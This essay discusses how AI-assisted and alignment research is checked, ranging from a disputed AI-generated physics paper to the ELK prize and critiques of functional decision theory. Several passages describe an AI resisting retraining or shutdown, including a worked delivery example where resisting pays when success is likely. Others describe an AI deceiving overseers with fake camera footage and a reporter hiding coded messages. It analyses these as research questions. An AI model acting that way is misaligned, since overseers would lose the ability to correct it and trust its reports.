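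Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, responded on 5 December 2025 in *We are in the era of Science Slop*. At first he saw no reason to doubt the mathematics, but complained that the paper was unnecessary because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had answered the question 35 years earlier. Two days later he added a more serious problem, which is that the test detects whether a theory is local (the law at each place depends only on conditions there), not whether it is nonlinear.

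Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, shows what the test misses. Suppose Alice and Bob share two entangled particles whose spins always turn out to be opposite when measured. In a nonlinear theory, the energy of Bob's particle might include the term

λ⟨Z⟩Z,

where Z is the spin, which is +1 for up and −1 for down, ⟨Z⟩ is its average value, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Before anyone measures, up and down are equally likely, so ⟨Z⟩ is 0 and the term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's must be down, so ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1 and the term appears at once, however far away Bob is. That conflicts with relativity, but this local theory passes GPT-5's test, which takes no account of entanglement or measurement.

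The paper accepts that a local theory like this meets the requirement if operations at distant places don't interfere with each other, but argues that nonlinearity destroys this condition. Oppenheim thinks that step is unjustified. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, argues that the paper's central claim is false, because the condition still holds and the equation still meets the requirement. In Diósi's account, faster-than-light signals come from measuring particles that were already entangled, which is a separate problem. The two critics describe the conflict with relativity differently, but both reject the paper's argument.

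Hsu defended the work in a reply under Oppenheim's post, saying that the new conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. He had also warned that AI can make mistakes that even experts miss, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*.

If the critics are right, several checks missed the paper's flaw before one found it. The AI models that checked the calculations missed it, as did the journal's referees and Oppenheim on his first reading. Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none identified the flaw until he pointed them towards it. GPT-5.1 then replied that his challenge was "exactly the right one". Newer models may do better, but a reviewer's agreement with an objection is weak evidence that the objection is right unless the reviewer would have rejected a bad one.

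Oppenheim found the problem within days of looking closely. But he had a particular reason to look, because OpenAI executives were presenting the paper as evidence of what AI could do. An obscure paper on the same subject might have gone unchallenged for years.

Woit, in *Theoretical Physics Slop* (2025), draws the much gloomier conclusion that fundamental physics has no way to recognise and suppress bad work, and he fears that AI will overwhelm the field with it. One paper can't establish that, especially one that drew two detailed rebuttals within three months, but it does show that competent-looking mathematics can pass review while answering the wrong question.

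AI-generated physics is easier to check when the question is already precise. The Harvard Gazette (2026) describes a group of physicists stuck on a problem about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed an answer, and another AI system proved it in 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week going through the solution and checking the calculations by hand. They already knew what they wanted to calculate, so they didn't have to judge whether the AI had chosen the right test.

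### What would show that checking keeps pace

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several experiments that could measure how well people check AI-written research. One team could have an AI hide errors in a set of papers while a second team uses AI to look for them. Researchers could ask non-experts to judge work that experts can grade, and see which kinds of help bring the non-experts' verdicts closer to the experts'. They could also give an AI the notes from a research project that finished after the AI's training cutoff, and check whether it reaches the right conclusions.

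It would be a good sign if reviewers kept finding at least the same share of planted errors as the AI writing the research became more capable. Results should be reported separately for each kind of error, because a team that finds 95% of coding mistakes but only 20% of mistaken shared assumptions might have a high average and still be unable to check a safety assessment. Some papers should contain no planted errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every error in the others.

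Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, so reviewers also need a way to estimate how many natural errors they have missed. Suppose two teams check the same papers separately. One finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, so together they have found 46. The second team found 60% of the first team's errors. If it found 60% of all the errors, there are 50 in total, and both teams missed four. The estimate would be too low if the teams tended to miss the same errors, as two copies of the same AI model would.

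Researchers would also have to record when each error appeared, when somebody found it, and whether a developer had already relied on the flawed result to release a model. An average delay could be misleading. If reviewers find nine errors in ten within two months but the tenth takes three years, the tenth is the one most likely to affect a release. Recent work will also look better than it is, because the errors that take longest to find will not have been found yet.

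Hidden-error tests could improve reviewers' checking as well as measure it. Kahneman and Klein found that experts need quick, clear feedback to develop good intuitions, but someone who reviews a safety assessment may never find out what they missed. Showing reviewers the planted errors after each test would give them some of that feedback, at least for the kinds of mistake that somebody knows how to plant.

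## Safeguards that alignment research could borrow

Reviewers trained on planted errors learn to find mistakes that somebody has already thought of. Mathematicians, physicists and philosophers have other safeguards, and alignment researchers have tried several of them.

### Checks from mathematics

The easiest safeguard is to label each claim as proved or conjectured, as Jaffe and Quinn wanted mathematicians to do. A label takes a few words and stops other people from unknowingly building on a guess, but it can't show that the guess is wrong. Many alignment posts already open with a note on their "epistemic status", but a single note is too coarse for a post that mixes a theorem, an analogy and a forecast.

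The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how far each part of a research programme has got, so anyone who wants to rely on one part can check its progress. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic by analysing the model's workings, without waiting for a catastrophe to turn up in a test. According to the post, its researchers have a method for one simple type of network that usually beats running the network on sampled inputs. They don't yet have a good way to describe the structure that training adds to a network, or even one non-trivial example that they fully understand. The post says that continued failure to find good toy examples "will be a huge red flag". ARC also hopes to notice when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons, but nobody has turned that hope into a precise conjecture.

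Labels like these also make it easier to update an argument when one of its assumptions is proved. The same post describes a way to estimate how many of the numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. The method starts from a guess of one half, which mathematicians can justify. It also assumes that numbers with even and odd counts of prime factors balance nearly as well as heads and tails in coin tosses. The post notes that this assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, so readers can treat it as proved since Alpöge's Lean-checked proof of the hypothesis in November 2026.

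A proof assistant catches gaps in a proof but does not detect a bad definition. Alignment researchers have used proof assistants on theorems including Irving's debate theorem and Lorell's theorem about natural latents. Using them now mainly takes the time of people who can judge the definitions.

A second, independent derivation can catch a mistake in the method itself, as happened when two counts of curves on the quintic threefold disagreed. It roughly doubles the work, and it can't catch an error in an assumption that both derivations share. It also requires two methods that should give the same precise answer, which alignment theory seldom has. ARC's estimates of a network's average output are an exception, because anyone can run the network many times and compare the average with the estimate.

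### Checks from physics

Physicists expect a new theory of gravity to give Newton's answers wherever gravity is weak and things move slowly. Alignment theorists can check new theories against established ones in a similar way. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst case within a range of probabilities, so if the range shrinks to a single number, it should behave like an ordinary agent that minimises its average loss. It does in the umbrella example. At a 40% chance of rain, the average loss without an umbrella is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, more than the loss of 1 from carrying one, so the agent carries it. At 20%, the average loss without it is only 0.8, so the agent leaves it at home.

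This check takes an afternoon and catches definitions that give silly results in familiar situations. It misses errors that appear only in situations where the new theory departs from the old one, and those situations matter most for alignment.

Recording predictions in advance also takes little time or money, and it prevents people from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result. It doesn't help if both sides of a dispute predict the same thing. Funding rival programmes costs much more, but it can reveal what the leading programme has overlooked, unless the rivals have overlooked it too. One funder tried both safeguards on agent foundations in 2016.

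### An outside review of agent foundations

When Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, was deciding how much to give MIRI, it asked for about five of MIRI's best recent results. Four of Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers and eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) assessed them. One staff member also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

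Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows what the reviewers caught. "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" is about software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. Gödel showed that a consistent logic of the kind such software would use can't prove its own consistency, so the software can't simply trust a successor that reasons as it does. The paper uses a proof assistant to automate a workaround, in which each stronger assumption about very large infinite sets lets the software trust one more generation of successors. The outside reviewer was impressed and thought only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, but nobody had tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

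"Inductive Coherence" is about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements so that they eventually become consistent with one another. One reviewer asked why the paper's conditions were the right ones. Another wanted natural examples where the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier ones didn't, which is the physicists' test of known cases. One of the funder's advisers noticed that a system could satisfy the definition and still treat an unproved statement as certain, as long as it would correct this after more computing. A proof assistant would have found none of these problems, because they concern whether the definition is adequate.

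The third paper, "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays", is about learning to predict computations whose results arrive later and later. A reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem depends on. In one of them, the proof applied a bound for fixed numbers to a random number. For example, the chance that ten dice total at least 50 is less than 1%, but if we replace 50 with whatever the total turns out to be, the chance becomes 100%. The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort.

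Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time and had co-written the paper, accepted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that the proof was "a bit lax". He also agreed that the lack of natural examples was a weakness of "Inductive Coherence". A co-author had already posted clarifications on two of the points, but Soares's reply doesn't mention the misused bound.

Before the reviews began, Soares wrote down how likely he thought each kind of verdict was. The table gives his percentages for the outside reviewers.

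| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What the outside reviewers wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 25 | 65 | 10 | One review, very favourable |
| Inductive Coherence | 20 | 60 | 20 | Two reviews, neither impressed |
| Unbounded Delays | 35 | 57 | 8 | Two reviews, both critical |

He had correctly expected complaints that the paper on delays ignored standard techniques, but he also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. Without that written record, it would be easy to forget that the gaps in the proof were a surprise.

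However, the predictions couldn't show whether MIRI's research was good. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If an unenthusiastic review is 80% likely in either case, receiving one is not evidence either way.

The funder's form also asked its advisers to explain why MIRI thought each paper mattered for AI risk before giving their own opinion. Philosophers do much the same when they state an opponent's argument at its strongest. The explanation takes a paragraph and can expose a misunderstanding early. One adviser wrote that MIRI expected reliable reasoning to resemble logical proof, and Soares replied that the systems he had in mind didn't need to resemble theorem provers any more than people do. The adviser left the question blank for "Inductive Coherence" because the paper never mentioned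 safety. The blank answer shows that the paper gave no argument for its relevance to AI risk, though an accurate summary of MIRI's argument wouldn't have shown that the argument was right.

Another question on the form was how the work might prove irrelevant. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Their answer recorded the bridging assumption, and ten years later all the leading AI systems are built with deep learning.

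Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, comparable to one to three years' work by an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor. It still gave MIRI $500,000, though it had considered giving $3 million over two years. One reason for funding the work was that few people were qualified to judge it, so Open Philanthropy's verdict might be wrong. Another was that the field benefits from having some people look for ways the standard approaches could fail. This is a reasonable way to fund a rival programme, because it keeps the work going while the funder stays open about its doubts.

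Soares's best reply was that neither "Inductive Coherence" nor the paper on delays was especially interesting alone. Their simple methods were incompatible, and trying to combine them led to logical induction. The outside reviewers never saw that result, because it was unfinished and MIRI had asked the funder to keep it confidential. In 2017 the funder gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside expert had reviewed the logical induction paper very favourably.

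So reviewing papers one at a time can undervalue an unfinished programme. It also requires reviewers with different expertise. The person who found the gaps in the proof was an expert on learning from delayed feedback, while the advisers knew more about AI safety, and few people could have done both jobs. Any journal for alignment theory will have the same difficulty.

### Proposing a scheme and then breaking it

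Philosophers look for counterexamples, and Paul Christiano made this the basis of a research method. In *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), he alternates between proposing a way to train an AI and telling a story about how it could go badly wrong, with the AI strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. If the story is plausible, he rejects the proposal, even if he has no idea how likely the story is. He wants a training method that works whatever neural networks turn out to be like.

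A simple proposal is to have an AI predict what cameras will show after each possible plan, and let people choose the plan whose video they like best. In Christiano's story of how this fails, the AI finds a plan that takes over the cameras and shows people a pleasant but false video. AI assistants could point out what people missed, as in debate, but the AI's knowledge of events off camera might come from an enormous search that no assistant can break into manageable steps. We could instead look only for models of the world that people can understand. As a counterexample, Christiano imagined an AI that simulates the world atom by atom and has no separate concept of the objects those atoms form.

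He then realised that this last story was impossible, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. This objection doesn't rule out a milder version, in which the AI's concepts are merely strange to us. The stories therefore need checking too, and filling in their details is a good way to do it.

The method is fast and catches proposals that depend on a lucky fact about how AI works. It misses any failure that nobody imagines. It can also reject good proposals, because Christiano treats a story as plausible until somebody shows otherwise. Rohin Shah asked him how he knew when a story was serious enough to justify abandoning a proposal, since people had raised a version of the objection to AI assistants years earlier. Christiano answered that his bar was low, and that he had never thought the assistants were beyond such objections.

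Christiano put the chance of finding a proposal that nobody could break at 25–50%. Even then he expected to have only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw. Those failed attempts would be the same kind of evidence as physicists' failure to find a rival to string theory, and their strength would depend just as much on how good the searchers are.

### A prize for surviving the counterexamples

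In early 2022 ARC invited others to try the method on a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen playing a film of it in front of the camera. The AI may know about the theft even though the video it predicts looks normal.

ARC wanted to train a "reporter" to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. An honest reporter would translate what the AI knows, while a dishonest one would work out what a person watching the video would believe and give that answer. People can grade the reporter only on questions whose answers they know, so both kinds do equally well in training.

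The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the counterexamples ARC already had. ARC offered at least $5,000 for any training method that it could break only with a new counterexample, and the top prize was $50,000.

Many entrants suggested rewarding the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the first AI's internal state. Honest answers should help, but a reporter could instead encode the useful information in its choice of words. Entrants therefore restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. ARC responded that the reporter could still hide a code in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Excluding irrelevant questions wouldn't be enough, because people can't check many of the relevant answers either when someone may have tampered with the cameras.

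Another proposal was to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world has hardly changed. If the thief raises the screen faster and faster over a series of thefts, until it goes up between two frames of the video, the honest reporter gives nearly the same answer each time, while the dishonest one suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny change inside the AI but can represent a huge change in the world, so the honest reporter's answers would jump too.

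The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. So about one proposal in six survived ARC's original list of counterexamples. ARC also had counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, and nobody won the top prize.

Most of the proposals explored approaches that ARC had already considered. This overlap suggests that few easy ideas are left to find, just as overlap between two reviewers' lists of errors suggests that few errors remain. But the entrants had worked from the same report and the same advice about what probably wouldn't work, so they were likely to miss the same ideas.

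ARC also wrote the rules, invented the counterexamples and judged the entries. It acknowledged that its standards had shifted slightly during the contest and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes. It also wasn't sure that its counterexample to one family of proposals, which compressed the AI's internal state, was computationally possible. An outside judge could have tested the counterexamples as hard as ARC tested the proposals.

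*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* says that ARC, which then had two researchers, ran the contest mostly to find people to hire. The contest was probably also a worthwhile way to teach the method, especially since *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* says that written accounts leave out most of the steps between proposing a solution and finding a counterexample.

### Counterexamples to a decision theory

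Counterexamples are less decisive when people disagree about whether the result is bad. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory. It tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding what its reasoning will conclude wherever that reasoning occurs, including in someone else's prediction of the agent.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal, which rejected it. He explained his objections on his blog in 2018. He thought the paper made a significant point but was unclear, badly connected to the existing literature and poorly argued. In one of his counterexamples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. The theory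 therefore recommends that he have children, even though he already exists and having them will only make him miserable.

William MacAskill, another philosopher, published a more extreme case in 2019. You must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100, while the left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that you can see. Long ago, someone put the bomb there after predicting that you would take the right-hand box. This person's predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Under functional decision theory, you should still take the left-hand box, because people who always do so save $100 and almost never find a bomb.

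MacAskill thought this was plainly wrong. Defenders of the theory replied that we should judge a policy by all the situations it might lead to, and that someone who always goes left does better overall. Both sides agree on what the theory implies, so the counterexample made their disagreement precise, but it couldn't make anyone give up the theory.

MacAskill's other main objection may be more serious for alignment. The theory assumes there is always a fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm, and he doubted this. Without such a fact, an engineer couldn't work out what the theory recommends.

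This safeguard took two philosophers a few days. The case also shows that a single review is a poor guide to what a profession thinks, since *The Journal of Philosophy* published a defence of the theory by Ben Levinstein and Soares in 2020.

Repeated surveys would show whether arguments like these bring people closer to agreement. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how likely AI was to lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% each time. But the median can stay the same while respondents disagree widely, and a survey can't show whether people who agree have made the same mistake. For conceptual claims, it would be more useful to ask the same people about each step of an argument every few years, as Bourget and Chalmers did for philosophy.

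### Whether strict standards would stifle early ideas

Atiyah feared that too much caution would make mathematics stagnate. The danger is greater in a field that is still looking for its definitions. Christiano points out that modern cryptography began with informal stories about how someone might learn part of a secret. Researchers only gradually turned these into exact definitions of security. If reviewers had insisted on exact definitions from the start, researchers might never have found them.

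Failed ideas can also be useful. In an email that Soares published with his reply, Yudkowsky gave the example of utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's idea for an AI that doesn't care whether people switch it off. The first version failed completely, but people who had seen it fail at least knew there was a problem to solve. Yudkowsky also expected the ideas that finally make AI safe to have very simple cores, which a reviewer would dismiss with "Oh I could have thought of that."

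He may be right about this, but a trivial idea would get the same reaction. If a field explains away every unimpressed reviewer, it loses one of its few ways to notice its mistakes. Christiano also concedes that most of theoretical computer science moves quickly to exact definitions, and that his own question is still very imprecise.

The standard should probably depend on how people want to use an idea. Someone exploring a new approach should label the guesses and look for counterexamples, since both take little effort and neither stops the work. If a developer wants to cite the idea as a reason to release a model, the idea should also have a checked proof of any theorem, a test of its bridging assumptions, and reviewers who didn't help develop it.

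### One claim put through the checks

Many arguments about AI risk rely on the claim that a capable AI will resist changes to its goals. The claim combines three things:

- **Formal part:** an agent that judges every plan by its current goal will resist a change to that goal whenever resisting is expected to serve the goal better.
- **Bridging assumption:** training produces AI systems that are enough like this agent.
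- **Prediction:** more capable models will try to avoid retraining more often when they have the chance, even if nobody has told them to protect a goal.

Suppose an AI runs a delivery service and cares only about punctuality. It now delivers 90% of parcels on time. Its developers want to retrain it to save money, after which 70% would be on time. If it resists and fails, they will replace it with a system that manages 50%. If p is the chance that resistance succeeds, the AI should resist when

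90p + 50(1 − p) > 70,

which means when p is more than one half. So the formal part doesn't say that a capable AI *will* resist. A perfect maximiser would accept retraining if it expected to lose the fight.

Just labelling the parts helps, because writers often move from this kind of calculation to a forecast without mentioning the assumption that connects them. A proof assistant would accept the formal part after a few lines of code, but nobody doubted that part. Independent derivations add less support than they seem to. Omohundro's argument, the coherence argument and Turner's theorem reach similar conclusions, but all three depend on the assumption that the AI maximises something. If trained systems don't, the three arguments could fail together.

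Testing the claim against known cases shows where it needs more conditions. A chess program chooses its moves to win but does nothing to stop its owner from changing it, because its plans contain only chess moves. Most people would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, yet many smokers would take one that made them stop wanting cigarettes. A good theory has to explain both reactions. One possible explanation is that the craving interferes with smokers' other goals, but a theory that relies on this must also predict which of an AI's goals would prevail when they conflict.

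Counterexamples rule out the claim that every capable AI would resist retraining. An AI that cares only about today's deliveries has no reason to resist being retrained tomorrow. Utility indifference suggests another exception. If the delivery AI gets a 20-point bonus whenever it accepts retraining, it expects 90 points whether it accepts or resists, so it gains nothing by resisting. However, it also has no reason to repair a broken retraining system. These examples show that such agents are possible, but not how often training would produce one.

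The strongest arguments on each side appear in the comments on *My research methodology*. One commenter observed that most physically possible bridges would fall down at once, but real bridges usually stand because engineers don't choose designs at random. Similarly, the prevalence of resistance among possible goals is weak evidence about the goals developers will actually produce. Another commenter replied that the comparison works only if somebody can design a bridge that stays up, and nobody yet knows how to do the equivalent for AI. Christiano preferred to compare an AI that turns on its developers with a computer that starts spying on its owner after opening a malicious file. Either may happen by default, but both seem to come from an avoidable design mistake. It remains an open question what share of possible goals developers' methods reach, and how many of those goals favour resistance.

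A survey could show whether people disagree about the formal part, the bridging assumption or the prediction. It should include experts from outside alignment, since people who expect AI to resist are more likely to join the field. The survey would still measure only opinions about how training works.

Rival programmes that record their predictions can provide a stronger safeguard. Suppose one group expects models to be maximisers and predicts that, in any pair, the more capable model has an 80% chance of resisting retraining more often. A rival group thinks training produces no stable goals and puts the chance at 50%. If the more capable model resists more often in nine of ten pairs tested, that result is about 27 times as likely under the first group's view as under the rival's. If it does so in only six, the result favours the rival view by about 2.3 to 1. Both figures assume independent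 pairs, and they overstate the evidence if all the models learned from similar data.

Some of the existing evidence is hard to score because nobody agreed beforehand what would count. For example, supporters of the claim can say that GLM-5.3's reasoning about later models shows it trying to protect goals, while critics can say it is only trying to do what its developers want. The groups would need to decide in advance how to classify such cases.

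Even a clear result would apply only to the models tested. In the delivery example, the AI accepts retraining when its chance of resisting successfully is below one half and resists when the chance is higher. A weak model could therefore comply every time, even though a stronger model following the same rule would resist. To distinguish such compliance from real indifference, researchers would have to convince a model that resistance would work and make sure it didn't suspect a test, but recent models often do.
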